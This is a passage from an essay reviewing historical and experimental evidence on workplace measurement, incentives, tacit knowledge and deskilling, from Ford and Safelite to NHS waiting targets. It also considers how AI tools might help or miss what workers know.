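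Boustan and colleagues measured who had jobs but didn't measure how much skill an operator's job required, and the earlier studies they review disagree about skill. One found that machine shops replaced machinists with unskilled machine tenders. In another, personnel managers at firms with the new tools asked for more skill from newly hired operators. The rise in productivity does count against the idea that automation served control more than efficiency, although the plants Noble studied used an earlier, less reliable generation of machines.

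### Why instructions run out

Glavin's missing step was a simple mistake, but even a carefully written tape or instruction card would leave out some knowledge. The philosopher Michael Polanyi held that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people who can ride a bicycle cannot explain how they keep their balance, so a manual based on interviews with them would be of little use. The economist Friedrich Hayek was more concerned with facts that people could easily state but that reach a central planner too late, such as which machine is idle this morning. The political scientist James Scott argued that formal plans depend on informal know-how that the planners do not record. Workers can bring a workplace almost to a halt by following its rules exactly, which is why unions sometimes "work to rule" instead of striking.

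AI may help with some of these problems more than others. A system that learns from recordings of people at work could pick up skills that workers, like Polanyi's cyclists, cannot explain, as record-playback did in a small way. It can deal with Hayek's problem only if the records are complete and up to date. Scott's problem is harder, because someone has to notice the informal know-how before a redesign of the job removes it.

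### Copier technicians and their stories

Orr and Crowfoot (1992), in *Design by Anecdote*, report that Xerox's official position was that its copier technicians needed only to be able to read and use hand tools, because the service documents would direct everything else. Julian Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, went out with the technicians and found that they improvised constantly. Information about a machine was often missing or unclear, and the customers were part of the problem too.

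When the technicians could not make sense of the facts about a fault, they told each other about similar faults they had met. Cox (2007), in *Reproducing Knowledge*, quotes Orr's description of this as "a way of pushing the facts around" to see whether another explanation fitted. A story also included where the fault had happened and who had fixed it, which helped the listener judge whether the same fix would work on the current fault. Technicians retold the good stories, so people who had not been there could use them. According to Works in Progress, the technicians solved their most baffling problems through this kind of discussion.

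None of this appeared in the company's figures, which tracked calls taken, calls closed, time spent and parts used. The company discouraged technicians from talking to each other. A redesign aimed at closing more calls might well have cut their long lunches together, and the loss would have become apparent only when a difficult fault came up. Brown and Duguid (1991) argue in *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice* that organizations often make this mistake, relying on manuals and job descriptions to improve work that people do quite differently.

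In Denver, Orr and some service managers decided to try giving technicians portable radios so they could talk to each other while working alone. The managers worried that if the radios saved time, the corporation would increase the workload. They resolved to let the technicians keep any time they saved, because otherwise the technicians would have good reason not to cooperate. The ratchet effect can therefore discourage people from sharing knowledge as well as from working faster.

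Xerox later built Eureka, a database where technicians wrote up each fix as a problem, a cause and a solution, and experts checked the entries. Technicians contributed out of professional pride, not for money. Cox does not dispute that Eureka worked or that it saved Xerox a lot of money. But the database left out the history of individual machines, how to handle customers, and the conversations in which technicians worked out a new fault together. It could hold much of what they had already discovered, but they still needed each other to find new fixes. Observation of this kind cannot show how much longer the repairs would have taken without the stories.

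### A material nobody could make

The American nuclear weapons programme is a clear case of an organization losing knowledge. In the 1980s a plant in Tennessee made Fogbank, a classified material used in warheads. When the government wanted more two decades later, almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left, and few records remained. The US Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reports that this contributed to a delay of at least a year and $69 million in extra costs.

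According to a 2009 article in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, engineers recreated the old process as closely as they could, but the product still came out wrong. They eventually found that one of the original ingredients had contained an impurity that the material needed and that modern purification removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so interviewing them before they left would not have helped. Nobody had deskilled these workers or pushed them for higher output. But an AI system asked to make a process cheaper or cleaner could easily remove something useful in the same way, because nobody would have recorded that it was useful.

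### Software that learns from the best workers

The closest recent counterpart to record-playback is in customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by text chat. An AI system suggested replies that the agents could use, change or ignore. It had learned from past conversations, including what distinguished those of the most successful agents. The company introduced the system gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet.

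Agents with the software resolved 15 per cent more issues an hour on average. The gain was about 30 per cent for the least skilled and least experienced. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who had the software did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not.

In the same study, agents who had been using the software still worked faster during outages than they had before they got it. This is some evidence that they had learned from its suggestions and were not just copying them.

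Taylor's hope of collecting what the best workers know and passing it to the rest therefore looks more realistic than it did at Lynn. Nobody had to interview the best agents or write out their methods as rules, and the other agents could overrule the software's suggestions. But almost everything a support agent does in a chat leaves a written record, which is not true of repairing a copier or running a lathe. The software also depends on the company's best agents. Products change, and the software will have less to learn from if those agents leave or start accepting its suggestions instead of finding better answers. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond ask whether firms should pay workers for the data they provide. They did not follow the company long enough to show whether its expertise grew or shrank.

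Other kinds of AI help can favour workers who are already skilled. Shirangi and Pittinsky cite a 2024 study of telemarketing by Nan Jia and colleagues, in which AI assistance greatly improved the creativity and performance of highly skilled workers but did little for others. The AI handled the routine opening of a sale and left the harder questions to people. It didn't give workers expert answers, so beginners had less to gain from it.

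### Skills that fade or never form

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), provides some evidence on whether experienced doctors lose skill. It compares colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in Poland during the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to point out possible growths in the bowel. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

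This is what deskilling would look like, and missing a growth can do real harm. But the centres also did many more colonoscopies afterwards, 1,382 in all compared with 795 before, and hurried doctors may miss more. When doctors did use AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, also below the earlier rate. Since AI usually helps doctors find more adenomas, the workload or the mix of patients had probably changed too. A comparison with centres that got busier without getting AI would help separate these explanations.

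In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin used a randomized trial to test whether beginners who use AI acquire a skill in the first place. They asked 52 programmers, mostly junior, to complete tasks with an unfamiliar code library, and gave half of them an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without the assistant. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference too small to rule out chance.

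Random assignment makes this experiment better evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study, although it covers only one short session. Its result seems to conflict with that of the support agents, who kept some of their gains when the software failed, but the agents had read and sent many replies over weeks or months, while a programmer could hand over the whole task at once. Within the AI group, people who asked the assistant for explanations, or asked it only about concepts, scored much better on the quiz than those who let it write everything. The programmers who delegated everything also finished fastest, so a manager who judged beginners by speed would have rewarded the ones who learned little.

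## Before-and-after comparisons of firms and public services

Observers like Roy and Orr could describe how a loss came about, but they could not tell whether the organization gained more than it lost. To find out, a researcher needs figures for the same organization before and after a change. Such figures exist for the Ford Motor Company, a chain of car-glass installers, a car plant in California and the English health service. In each case the targeted numbers improved, but it is harder to tell why they improved or what was lost as a result.

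### Ford's five-dollar day

In 1908 Ford had about 450 employees, many of them skilled craftsmen, and built 10,607 cars. In 1913 it had about 14,000 employees and built 248,307 cars. Over those years, its engineers designed most of the skill out of the work. They had parts made precisely enough to fit without filing, bought machines that did only one job, and in April 1913 began installing moving assembly lines. *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* (Raff and Summers, 1986) quotes a student who worked at Ford some years later and thought most jobs took five to ten minutes to master.

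The new workers did not stay. In 1913 Ford hired more than 50,000 men to maintain an average workforce of 13,623, a turnover of 370 per cent in a city where 200 per cent was common. On an average day, one man in ten was absent. About 7,300 left in March alone, and 71 per cent of them simply stopped coming. The economist John Commons said workers like these were conducting "a continuous unorganized strike". Yet Ford's profits in 1912 were 132 per cent of its tangible assets, so nobody could have detected a labour problem from the accounts.

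An internal study that summer attributed turnover to long hours, low pay and, above all, bad foremen. In October Ford raised wages by 15 per cent and took away the foremen's power to fire men at will. Turnover fell that month but apparently rose sharply again in November and December. In January 1914 the company cut the working day from nine hours to eight and raised minimum pay from about $2.34 a day to $5. The offer excluded women and most men under 22. Workers also had to pass a home visit from one of 150 inspectors, who checked for drinking, dirt and a lack of savings.

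| | 1913 | 1914 | 1915 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average workforce | 13,623 | 12,115 | 18,028 |
| Workers who left | 50,448 | 6,508 | 2,931 |
| Turnover | 370% | 54% | 16% |
| Net income | $27.1 million | $31.8 million | $40.3 million |

Absence at Ford fell from 10 per cent in October 1913 to 2.5 per cent a year later. Raff and Summers estimate that output per worker rose by 40 to 70 per cent, after allowing for the season and the existing trend. The labour cost of a Model T chassis still rose, from $17.03 to $24.39 over the year, but its total cost fell from about $162 to $156. Part of the fall came from cheaper materials, because Ford had begun making parts it used to buy.

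Ford also saved a little by training fewer new men. Raff and Summers put the cost of breaking in a new worker at no more than about $30, a week's pay at the new rate. Adjusted for the recession that began in 1913, the share of men leaving each day fell by 0.52 percentage points. The saving was therefore 0.0052 × $30, or about 16 cents per man per day. That covered 6 per cent of the $2.66 daily raise, or 19 per cent on the most favourable monthly figures. The $30 leaves out some costs of turnover, such as being short-handed without warning. But Ford could replace people cheaply because it had made its jobs so easy to learn. By the same arithmetic, a modern warehouse operator with high turnover might find it cheaper to keep hiring than to make people want to stay.

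Most of the return probably came from harder work. William Klann, a production foreman, recalled that managers wanted twice as much work for twice the wages, so "we just simply turned up the speed of the lines". The raise made this possible because men who could not earn $5 elsewhere had a reason to put up with the pace. But Ford was also extending the assembly lines and adding supervisors, and the recession made any job worth keeping. The figures don't show how much each of these causes contributed. Raff also changed his mind about the motive. In *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford* (1988), he rejects theories that high wages pay for themselves through output, and argues that Ford shared its profits because workers might have acted together against the company. Workers had leverage because a stoppage at one point on an assembly line can halt everyone else.

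Ford's accounts also left out how tired the men were. Charles Madison, a skilled mechanic, went back to his old job at Dodge because after a day at Ford he was too tired to read or go to a concert. Another worker thought it would almost take a rifle to get the average Ford employee off the payroll. Both men are believable, since Madison could easily find other work and most Ford workers had no comparable offer. Ford could also afford to buy cooperation because it had 96 per cent of the market for cheap cars. Few firms that speed up their work could double wages to keep their workers.

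### Piece rates at Safelite

Safelite, the largest installer of car glass in the United States, changed its pay more gradually, and it had records for each worker. In the early 1990s the company centralized its telephones and dispatching. Its new computer system showed that installers fitted an average of 2.5 pieces of glass a day, although a windshield took less than an hour. *Performance Pay at Safelite Auto Glass (A)* (Hall, Lazear and Madigan, 2000) reports one manager's complaint that some installers spent too much time playing cards. But the warehouse also supplied the wrong part 10 to 20 per cent of the time and installers often could not find the customer, problems that paying them more to hurry would not have fixed.

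In 1994 and 1995, Safelite moved its installers from hourly wages to about $20 for each piece of glass, with a guaranteed minimum of roughly $11 an hour. Lazear (2000), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, found that output per worker rose by 44 per cent and that profits also rose.

An earlier version of the study, Lazear (1996), separates the sources of the gain. It covers 3,707 installers over 19 months. Because Safelite switched them at different times, Lazear could compare the same person under both systems while allowing for the month and year, which matter because the trade depends on storms and traffic. The overall gain was 0.36 on a logarithmic scale, or about 43 per cent. For the same worker it was 0.20, or about 22 per cent. A little over half of the gain therefore came from the same people producing more. The rest came mainly from a change in who worked there, though the order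 in which Safelite switched its branches may also have contributed.

Selection worked through pay. At the same hourly wage, a fast installer earned no more than a slow one, but could earn much more on piece rates. Turnover rose after the change, but much less among the most productive workers. Selection raised Safelite's productivity, but not necessarily the industry's. If Safelite hired a fast installer from a competitor, the competitor lost what Safelite gained. If every firm had switched to piece rates, most of the selection gain would have cancelled out, leaving a productivity gain closer to 22 per cent.

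Installers shared in the gain, as a given worker's pay rose by about 10 per cent. The labour cost of fitting a piece of glass averaged $44 under hourly wages and $35 under piece rates.

Safelite protected quality by penalizing installers for bad work. An installer whose windshield broke had to replace it in his own time and pay for the glass before he got any more paid jobs. The company also used a system that assigned the repair to a random colleague in the same shop, without pay. The colleagues knew who had caused the problem and pressed him to improve or leave. In terms of the multitask model, Safelite had added a penalty for neglecting quality, the task that the piece rate left out.

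This works only for faults that someone notices. Lazear says most bad installations show up quickly as broken glass, but a windshield with a weak bond might hold until a crash. Customers may also mind things that are not defects. *The High Quality of Piece Rate*, by Silverman and Perekoppi, found that technicians on piece rates at a large home-services firm worked faster than those on hourly wages and had similar defect rates, but scored lower on customer satisfaction.

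Paid sick leave at Safelite fell by almost 60 per cent, which Lazear counts as a gain in productivity. Almost all of the fall came from turnover, since workers who took more sick leave left and the company hired people who took less. Some of those who left may have been shirking and others may have been ill, but the payroll data do not show which were which.

Lazear found no sign of the output ceilings that Roy described. Workers holding to a common ceiling would have produced similar amounts, but the spread in output at Safelite widened. Installers often worked alone at customers' homes, where colleagues would have struggled to enforce a limit. The guarantee may also have helped. Safelite originally planned to lower it by about 30 per cent after twelve weeks, which installers took as a pay cut, but the plan Lazear studied kept it near the old hourly wage. Nineteen months is also a short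 time to learn whether a firm will cut its rates.

### Giving workers the stopwatch at NUMMI

General Motors closed its plant in Fremont, California, in 1982. The plant reopened two years later as New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), a joint venture that Toyota managed. About 85 per cent of the first production workers had worked at the old plant, and they kept the same union. Paul Adler, a management researcher, described the result in *Time-and-Motion Regained*, a 1993 article in the *Harvard Business Review*.

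At the old plant, industrial engineers had timed the jobs and written the methods. At NUMMI, team members timed one another with stopwatches, broke the best performance into its parts and looked for ways to improve each part. They compared their results with those of the team on the other shift, then wrote a standard that both teams followed. This was close to Taylor's routine for time study, except that the workers did what he had assigned to the planning department.

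According to Adler, by the end of 1986 NUMMI was more than twice as productive as the old plant and more productive than any other General Motors plant. Its quality was almost as high as that of Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan. Absence fell from between 20 and 25 per cent to 3 or 4 per cent. The old plant had closed with more than 2,000 grievances outstanding, while workers at NUMMI filed about 700 in its first eight years.

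NUMMI prescribed each job in as much detail as Taylor could have wanted, yet it did not meet much resistance. The workers who timed the jobs there also did them and had to live with the resulting standards, unlike the man who timed the molders at Watertown. The comparison suggests that who sets the standard matters a good deal, perhaps more than whether anyone measures the work.

This evidence is only suggestive, because almost everything else changed too. The plant built a different car, based on a Toyota design, under new managers and a new production system with far fewer job categories. It had a smaller workforce, and the workers who had hated the old plant most may not have applied. The workers had also just seen the plant close, which gave them good reason to cooperate with anyone who reopened it.

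One of these changes, NUMMI's promise not to lay people off except in a severe crisis, bears directly on the ratchet effect. When sales fell in 1988, NUMMI kept its workers and gave them training and improvement projects. A team that found a quicker method could report it without fearing that someone would lose a job. Without the promise, the same workers with the same stopwatches might have hidden quicker methods. To separate the effect of job security from the effect of teams setting their own standards, a plant would have had to let some teams set their own standards while engineers timed the others, with the same car, managers and job security for everyone.

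The teams wrote the method, but managers still decided the speed of the line and how many people worked on it. According to Adler's *Democratic taylorism*, some observers of this arrangement praised the teamwork and the wider range of skills, while others saw "management by stress". Adler and Robert Cole also compared NUMMI with Uddevalla, a Volvo plant in Sweden where small teams built whole cars. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Point/Counterpoint*, a critic objects that their article treated "revamped and intensified Taylorism" as the only way to organize effective learning in this kind of production.

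Low absence is not conclusive, since strict attendance rules can also reduce it. In 1993 safety regulators cited NUMMI for paying too little attention to ergonomics when it introduced a new model. Figures on hours per car do not include strain injuries, and workers who write their own standards can still write ones that hurt them.

### Waiting-time targets in England

In the early 2000s the British government set numerical targets for hospitals and ambulance services in England, published ratings and threatened the jobs of managers who failed. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) described this as targets combined with "an element of terror" and compared it with Soviet planning.

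Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and their recorded performance improved greatly. But Bevan and Hood report that about a third of the services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under eight minutes. Services also differed in when they started the clock and in which calls they counted as life-threatening. The share of emergency calls counted as life-threatening ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent, which is hard to explain by differences in how ill people were.

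The best-known target for emergency departments was four hours. NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* explains that from 2004, hospitals had to discharge, admit or transfer 98 per cent of patients within four hours of arrival. This was later lowered to 95 per cent. Hospitals gamed this target as well. Bevan and Hood describe patients waiting in ambulances outside until the department was confident of seeing them within four hours. Some hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the week when the government measured their performance. In 2004–05 most hospitals reported that 96 per cent of patients had stayed less than four hours, but the figure in an independent survey of patients was 77 per cent.

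*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) tested whether England's four-hour target did more harm than good. Without a target, the number of patients leaving should change smoothly from one minute to the next, but far more left just before four hours. The researchers estimated what the pattern would have been without the target and compared it with the actual one, looking at treatment and deaths as well as waits. For patients whom the target affected, stays were shortened by 21 minutes and mortality fell by 14 per cent. Doctors also treated these patients more intensively and admitted more of them, perhaps partly because admission stopped the clock.

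The Institute for Fiscal Studies estimates this at about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13 alone, at a cost per year of healthy life similar to that of other treatments the health service pays for. VoxEU reports that deaths fell more among groups of patients whose waits fell more, but not among those whose admissions rose more. This suggests that shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, saved those lives, though the comparison shows only a correlation.

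A gamed target can still do good because cheating and real improvement can happen together. Suppose that 100 patients would have waited more than four hours. The hospital speeds up care for 60 of them, records a false time for 20 and leaves the other 20 waiting. It then reports 80 fewer long waits, which overstates the gain by a third, but 60 people still got faster care. Unlike cutting off calls at a call centre, seeing a sick patient sooner can help directly, even if the doctor's only motive is to meet the target. Neth's comparison also implies that a proxy does most good where people were neglecting the thing it measures, and long waits had been a familiar complaint in England.

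Other sources mostly also link shorter waits to fewer deaths. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* describes an observational study of more than 5 million patients in England. The study found one extra death within 30 days for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed to between six and eight hours, though very busy hospitals may have had other problems besides delay. New Zealand's six-hour target was associated with hundreds fewer deaths, according to the Health Research Council of New Zealand. Open Forum reports that a four-hour limit in Australia reduced crowding but had no clear effect on deaths within 30 days.

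The estimate for England does not invalidate what Bevan and Hood found, because they described the first years of the system and the 15,000 deaths are an estimate for one later year. Gruber and colleagues studied patients in emergency departments, so their figures would not include any harm to someone whose operation a hospital cancelled to free a bed.

### What a better number leaves open

In *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006), Bevan and Hood point out that the figures can show a target as met in four different situations. Performance may have improved everywhere, or it may have improved where it was measured and worsened elsewhere. Staff may have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or they may have missed it and reported that they met it.

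An independent outcome can help distinguish real improvement from false reporting. Deaths are harder to reclassify than waiting times, so the fall in mortality makes it unlikely that the four-hour target produced nothing but false reporting. The fall is also a net effect, which includes any deaths among the same patients that hurried decisions caused. No similar measure exists for Ford, because nobody recorded the men's health before and after the lines sped up, and researchers cannot do so now. Someone has to choose such measures before a redesign begins, including a few that nobody expects to change.

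Separating the effects of different changes also takes planning. Of the four sets of figures, Safelite's are the clearest because the company changed pay in stages, but its dispatching system was also new. An AI system could easily change an organization's pay, rotas and job descriptions in the same week. If output then rose, managers would not know which change had raised it or which had done harm. Introducing one change at a time, in some departments before others, would delay part of the gain, but managers could see which changes to keep.

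## Field experiments on measuring, paying and scheduling workers

Lazear could estimate the effect of piece rates at Safelite because the company happened to switch its branches to them at different times. In a field experiment, researchers create that kind of comparison on purpose. They choose at random which workplaces get a change, so a recession or a new product should, on average, affect both groups equally. Most experiments on managing workers cover only a few workplaces, but they come closer to isolating a cause than the records from Bethlehem or Ford.

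### Free consulting for Indian textile firms

Some of the best evidence in favour of systematic management comes from textile firms around Mumbai. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) gave free consulting to a random selection of these firms and compared their performance with the rest. According to *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, the 17 firms had 28 plants and employed about 270 people each. Many of the factory floors were dirty and disorganized. On average, 19 per cent of the workers spent their time checking cloth and mending faults.

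The consultants first spent about 15 days in every plant, where they set up measures of output, quality, stock and energy use and recommended changes. They then spent another four months helping the plants of 11 firms introduce practices from a list of 38. These included keeping the floor tidy, maintaining machines routinely, analysing defects every day and paying workers and managers partly for performance. The other six firms got the recommendations but little help carrying them out.

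In the plants that got the full treatment, defects fell by about half and output rose by 9.4 per cent. Productivity, which compares output with all the labour, materials and equipment used, rose by 17 per cent in the first year. Profit rose by an estimated $325,000 a year per plant. Within three years, the treated firms had opened more new plants than the others.

The drop in defects shows that the plants did not raise output by making worse cloth, which would have been a hidden cost. The comparison may understate the benefit, since the other six firms also received a diagnosis. But with so few firms, one or two unusual ones could have changed the result a lot. The practices also came as a package, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from tidier floors and how much from incentive pay. None of these figures measure how tired the weavers were or what they thought of the new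 system.

The firms also had a lot of room to improve. Much of the gain came from fixing faults and keeping machines running, just as Taylor's consultants had gained most by removing delays. A firm that already tracks its defects and maintains its looms would gain less from the same advice and, by Neth's argument about proxies, could lose more from a bad target.

The researchers' evidence on why the owners had not made such profitable changes earlier is speculative, but it suggests that the owners either had never heard of the practices or did not believe they would be profitable. An AI system that only advised managers could help with that problem at much lower cost than a team of consultants.

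For *Do Management Interventions Last?*, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) returned to the plants nine years after the experiment. The treated plants had dropped about half the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the untreated ones. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread to other firms. Two of the most common reasons given for dropping a practice were that managers had left and directors were short of time. So even a fully written procedure can depend on someone who cares enough to keep it going.

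### A better die that cutters did not want

Sialkot, Pakistan, has a cluster of firms that make footballs. A traditional ball has 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons (NBER, *Organizational Barriers to Adoption of New Technology*, 2015), which workers cut from sheets of artificial leather. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues invented a cutting die that wasted less of the material and gave it to a random subset of the firms (*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, 2017). Nearly all of them stood to gain from it, but after 15 months few were using it.

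The researchers suspected the pay system. Firms paid their cutters by the piece, so a cutter earned nothing by saving material, and the new die slowed him down, at least at first. Suppose, with invented figures, that he cuts panels for 200 balls a day at 2 rupees a ball and earns 400 rupees. If the die slows him to 180 balls, he earns 360. If it also saves 3 rupees' worth of material on each ball, the owner saves 540 rupees a day. The owner could make up the cutter's missing 40 rupees and keep the other 500, but under the old piece rate the cutter simply loses the 40 rupees. He therefore has reason to discourage the owner from using the die, and an owner who does not cut panels himself may have to rely on what the cutter tells him.

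To test this, Atkin and colleagues ran a second experiment among the firms that already had the die. They offered one cutter and one printer in each firm a single payment of about a month's earnings if they showed the owner that they could use it. The payment was small for the firm, but it significantly increased adoption. J-PAL's *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* reports that the ability of workers and managers, the size of the firm and the quality of its output did not explain which firms adopted the die.

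Because the researchers assigned the offer at random, it very probably caused the higher adoption. It is less certain how the offer worked, since the money gave the cutter a reason to cooperate but the demonstration also let the owner see the die working. Either way, the cutter could supply information that the owner lacked. The researchers paid the money themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that owners would have thought to pay it.

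An AI system with the right figures for material and labour could have correctly recommended the die, and the firms might still not have used it because the piece rate stayed the same. If the system had asked the cutters whether the die worked, they would probably have given it the same discouraging answer they gave the owners. In the multitask model, saving material was the task that the pay scheme did not reward.

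### Counting every trouser leg and jacket sleeve

An Indian factory that made men's suits began tracking its sewing workers electronically. The tracking did not involve pay. Ranganathan and Benson (2020), in *A Numbers Game*, treated the change as a natural experiment because the factory chose who got the trackers for reasons unrelated to how well people worked. It put the trackers on the production lines nearest the offices of the engineers who maintained them.

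Each worker scanned a tag on a garment before sewing it, and a small screen showed how many pieces she had done and her efficiency as a percentage of the target. The factory continued to pay a fixed daily wage. Supervisors did not use the data, and the workers knew this. The data was stored on a computer on another floor, and the researchers learned that nobody had ever downloaded the individual figures. The experiment therefore comes close to showing the effect of measuring output separately from pay and supervision.

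The factory measured a line's efficiency by dividing the time allowed for a garment by the time the line actually took. A line that took 50 minutes over a 30-minute garment was 60 per cent efficient. Between 2009 and 2014, average efficiency changed as follows:

| Production lines | Before tracking | After tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Trousers, two lines with trackers | 64.2% | 73.0% |
| Trousers, seven lines without | 59.4% | 60.1% |
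| Jackets, one line with trackers | 68.8% | 63.9% |
| Jackets, two lines without | 57.5% | 62.1% |

Compared with the untracked lines, efficiency rose by 8.1 percentage points on trousers and fell by 9.4 points on jackets. Across all twelve lines, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. A manager who looked only at the overall average would have concluded that the trackers made no difference, when they had probably helped one group of workers and harmed another.

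The difference seems to come from how complex the work was. The factory allowed about 29 minutes for a pair of trousers and 88 for a jacket. The researchers found a similar pattern within the trouser lines when they compared simple operations, such as attaching a care label (about 11 seconds), with complex ones, such as attaching a waistband (57 seconds). Efficiency rose by about 5 points on the simple operations, although that estimate is fairly uncertain, and fell by about 4 on the complex ones.

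Ranganathan and a research assistant spent a year on the factory floor and interviewed 26 workers. People on simple tasks said the numbers made dull work a game they played against themselves. One, who sewed coin pockets, tried to beat the previous day's figure and said that "each day is a competition". Many aimed for 100 per cent, although the engineers expected only 80. Like the game Burawoy described, this made the hours pass faster, but each worker played alone and for no bonus.

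Jacket workers were drawn into the game too, but they disliked it. They thought of their work as a craft in which a wrinkle mattered as much as a missed piece, but the screen counted only pieces. Some said the machine reduced them to a number. Their output apparently fell because the count left out what they cared about. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model cannot explain the fall, because the workers' pay did not depend on the count.

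The jacket result comes from a single tracked line, so anything else that happened to that line could have produced it. That line had also been the more efficient one before tracking, and an unusually good line often slips back towards the average. Ranganathan and Benson tested for this and concluded that it did not explain their results. Scanning time does not explain them either, because a few seconds of scanning would take up a larger share of an 11-second task than of a 57-second one, and the short tasks were the ones where efficiency rose. The evidence for the explanation about games and craft is weaker than the efficiency figures, because it comes from interviews held more than a year after the trackers arrived, when workers may already have known their results.

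### Behind a curtain in a phone factory

In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a mobile phone factory in southern China where managers had tried to make everything visible. The factory had 14,000 people and was the second-largest of its kind in the world at the time. Managers could see across the whole floor, everyone's hat colour showed their job and rank, and computers tracked the output and quality of each line.

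Bernstein arranged for three students who had grown up in China to work on the lines for a month, and told only three senior managers who they were. The other operators showed the students quicker ways to do each task, then taught them to stop using them whenever a manager or customer came near. For example, operators were supposed to peel off each barcode label, stick it on the board, and later take the board out of its rack again to scan it. Instead, they scanned the labels while they were still lined up on the roll and stuck them on with one hand, which one student thought was at least four times as fast.

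Unlike the machinists Roy worked with, these operators earned a flat rate for each shift, but they still hid the methods that helped them meet their targets and left the suggestion boxes empty. They expected trouble for departing from the posted instructions, and explaining a better method took time and required data they didn't have. A training coordinator who had worked her way up from the line said managers would ask, "How do we know how much value this has?"

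The workers also hid less flattering practices. Every hour, an operator wrote the line's output on a whiteboard, and the number always matched the target, however fast the line had run. Some lines put two people at stations meant for one and led the extra workers away when a visitor was due. An AI system trained on the whiteboard figures and on video of these workers under observation would have learned the slow method, the wrong staffing and false hourly output.

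Bernstein returned to run an experiment, planning to make the lines more visible. But while workers were hanging a curtain between two lines, an operator said they would be much more productive if curtains closed off the whole line, so he tested her idea instead. The factory had about 16 lines making data cards, each with a day crew and a night crew. He picked two lines at random and surrounded them with curtains for five months.

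The four crews behind the curtains raised their average output from 216 good units an hour to 240, or 11 per cent, while the other 28 crews stayed at about 218. Bernstein puts the gain at as much as 10 to 15 per cent, though some of his statistical models imply about 7. The night crews thought the curtains were for something the day crews were doing, yet their output rose more than the day crews' did, which suggests that they weren't working harder just because they knew they were in an experiment.

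Operators gave three reasons for the improvement and considered them about equally important. First, they could move to wherever work was piling up, and some learned their neighbours' jobs to do this. Second, they could try new methods before having to defend them, and they tried 16 in the first week. On one line, operators who could not read the English error messages on their computers copied them down, and a line supporter got an engineering manager to translate them. The operators could then fix simple faults without waiting for an engineer. Third, operators were interrupted less and no longer had to watch for managers.

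The curtain hid how people worked, but computers still reported their output and quality. After about a month, the analysts noticed the improvement and managers went inside to see what had changed. The experiment supports the idea that people may find better methods if they have some time to try them unobserved, but it does not show that workers do better when nobody measures them.

With only two lines, the results could partly reflect who led them. The figures also measure output per line, not per worker, so if the curtains made it easier to keep extra people at a station, some of the gain came from more labour rather than better methods. Cameras and sensors may also affect workers differently from the managers on this factory floor. Operators could see a manager coming and change what they were doing, but under constant recording they would have to give up their shortcuts or use them openly.

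### Steady shifts at Gap

Shops often set shifts to match forecasts of customer numbers, so a worker's hours can change from week to week. Matching shifts to demand keeps the shop from paying people to stand around, and scheduling software can do it well. Gap, the American clothing chain, let researchers test whether steadier shifts would cost it money.

Twenty-eight stores in San Francisco and Chicago took part in a scheduling experiment from November 2015 to August 2016, according to UChicago News, and the researchers randomly chose 19 of them to change their schedules. Managers in those stores gave shifts fixed start and end times and gave more workers the same shifts each week. Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, reported a 7 per cent rise in median sales and a 5 per cent rise in labour productivity. Equitable Growth's *New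 research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* gives lower sales figures from a later analysis in *Management Science*, which found 3.3 per cent more sales and 1.8 per cent less labour, for a 5.1 per cent gain in productivity.

The 5.1 per cent is an average over all 19 stores, including those where managers only partly followed the plan. Soon's *What Happened When a Retailer Randomized Stable Scheduling?* also gives an estimated gain of 16.4 per cent from the same analysis, after adjusting for how closely stores followed the plan. The larger figure depends more on the researchers' statistical model. The average is the safer estimate because managers who follow a plan carefully may also run their stores better in other ways.

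Equitable Growth attributes the gain to greater effort and less lateness. Susan Lambert, one of the researchers, said that steadier schedules also helped to keep senior staff, who know more about the products and how the store works. Scheduling to a forecast therefore had a hidden cost. Software can find idle hours on the payroll and remove them, but there is no record of the sales a store misses because its best assistant has left.

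A better forecast might not have revealed that cost, because the loss came from how people responded to changing hours, not from errors in predicting customers. A scheduling system could account for it if it had data on lateness, quitting and experience, and could test steadier shifts in some stores. The Gap trial changed several practices at once, so it cannot show which a firm most needs to copy. Managers could often also add a few hours to the payroll, but that is unlikely to explain the result because the stores with steadier shifts used less labour overall.

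### Redesigning a simulated system in Germany

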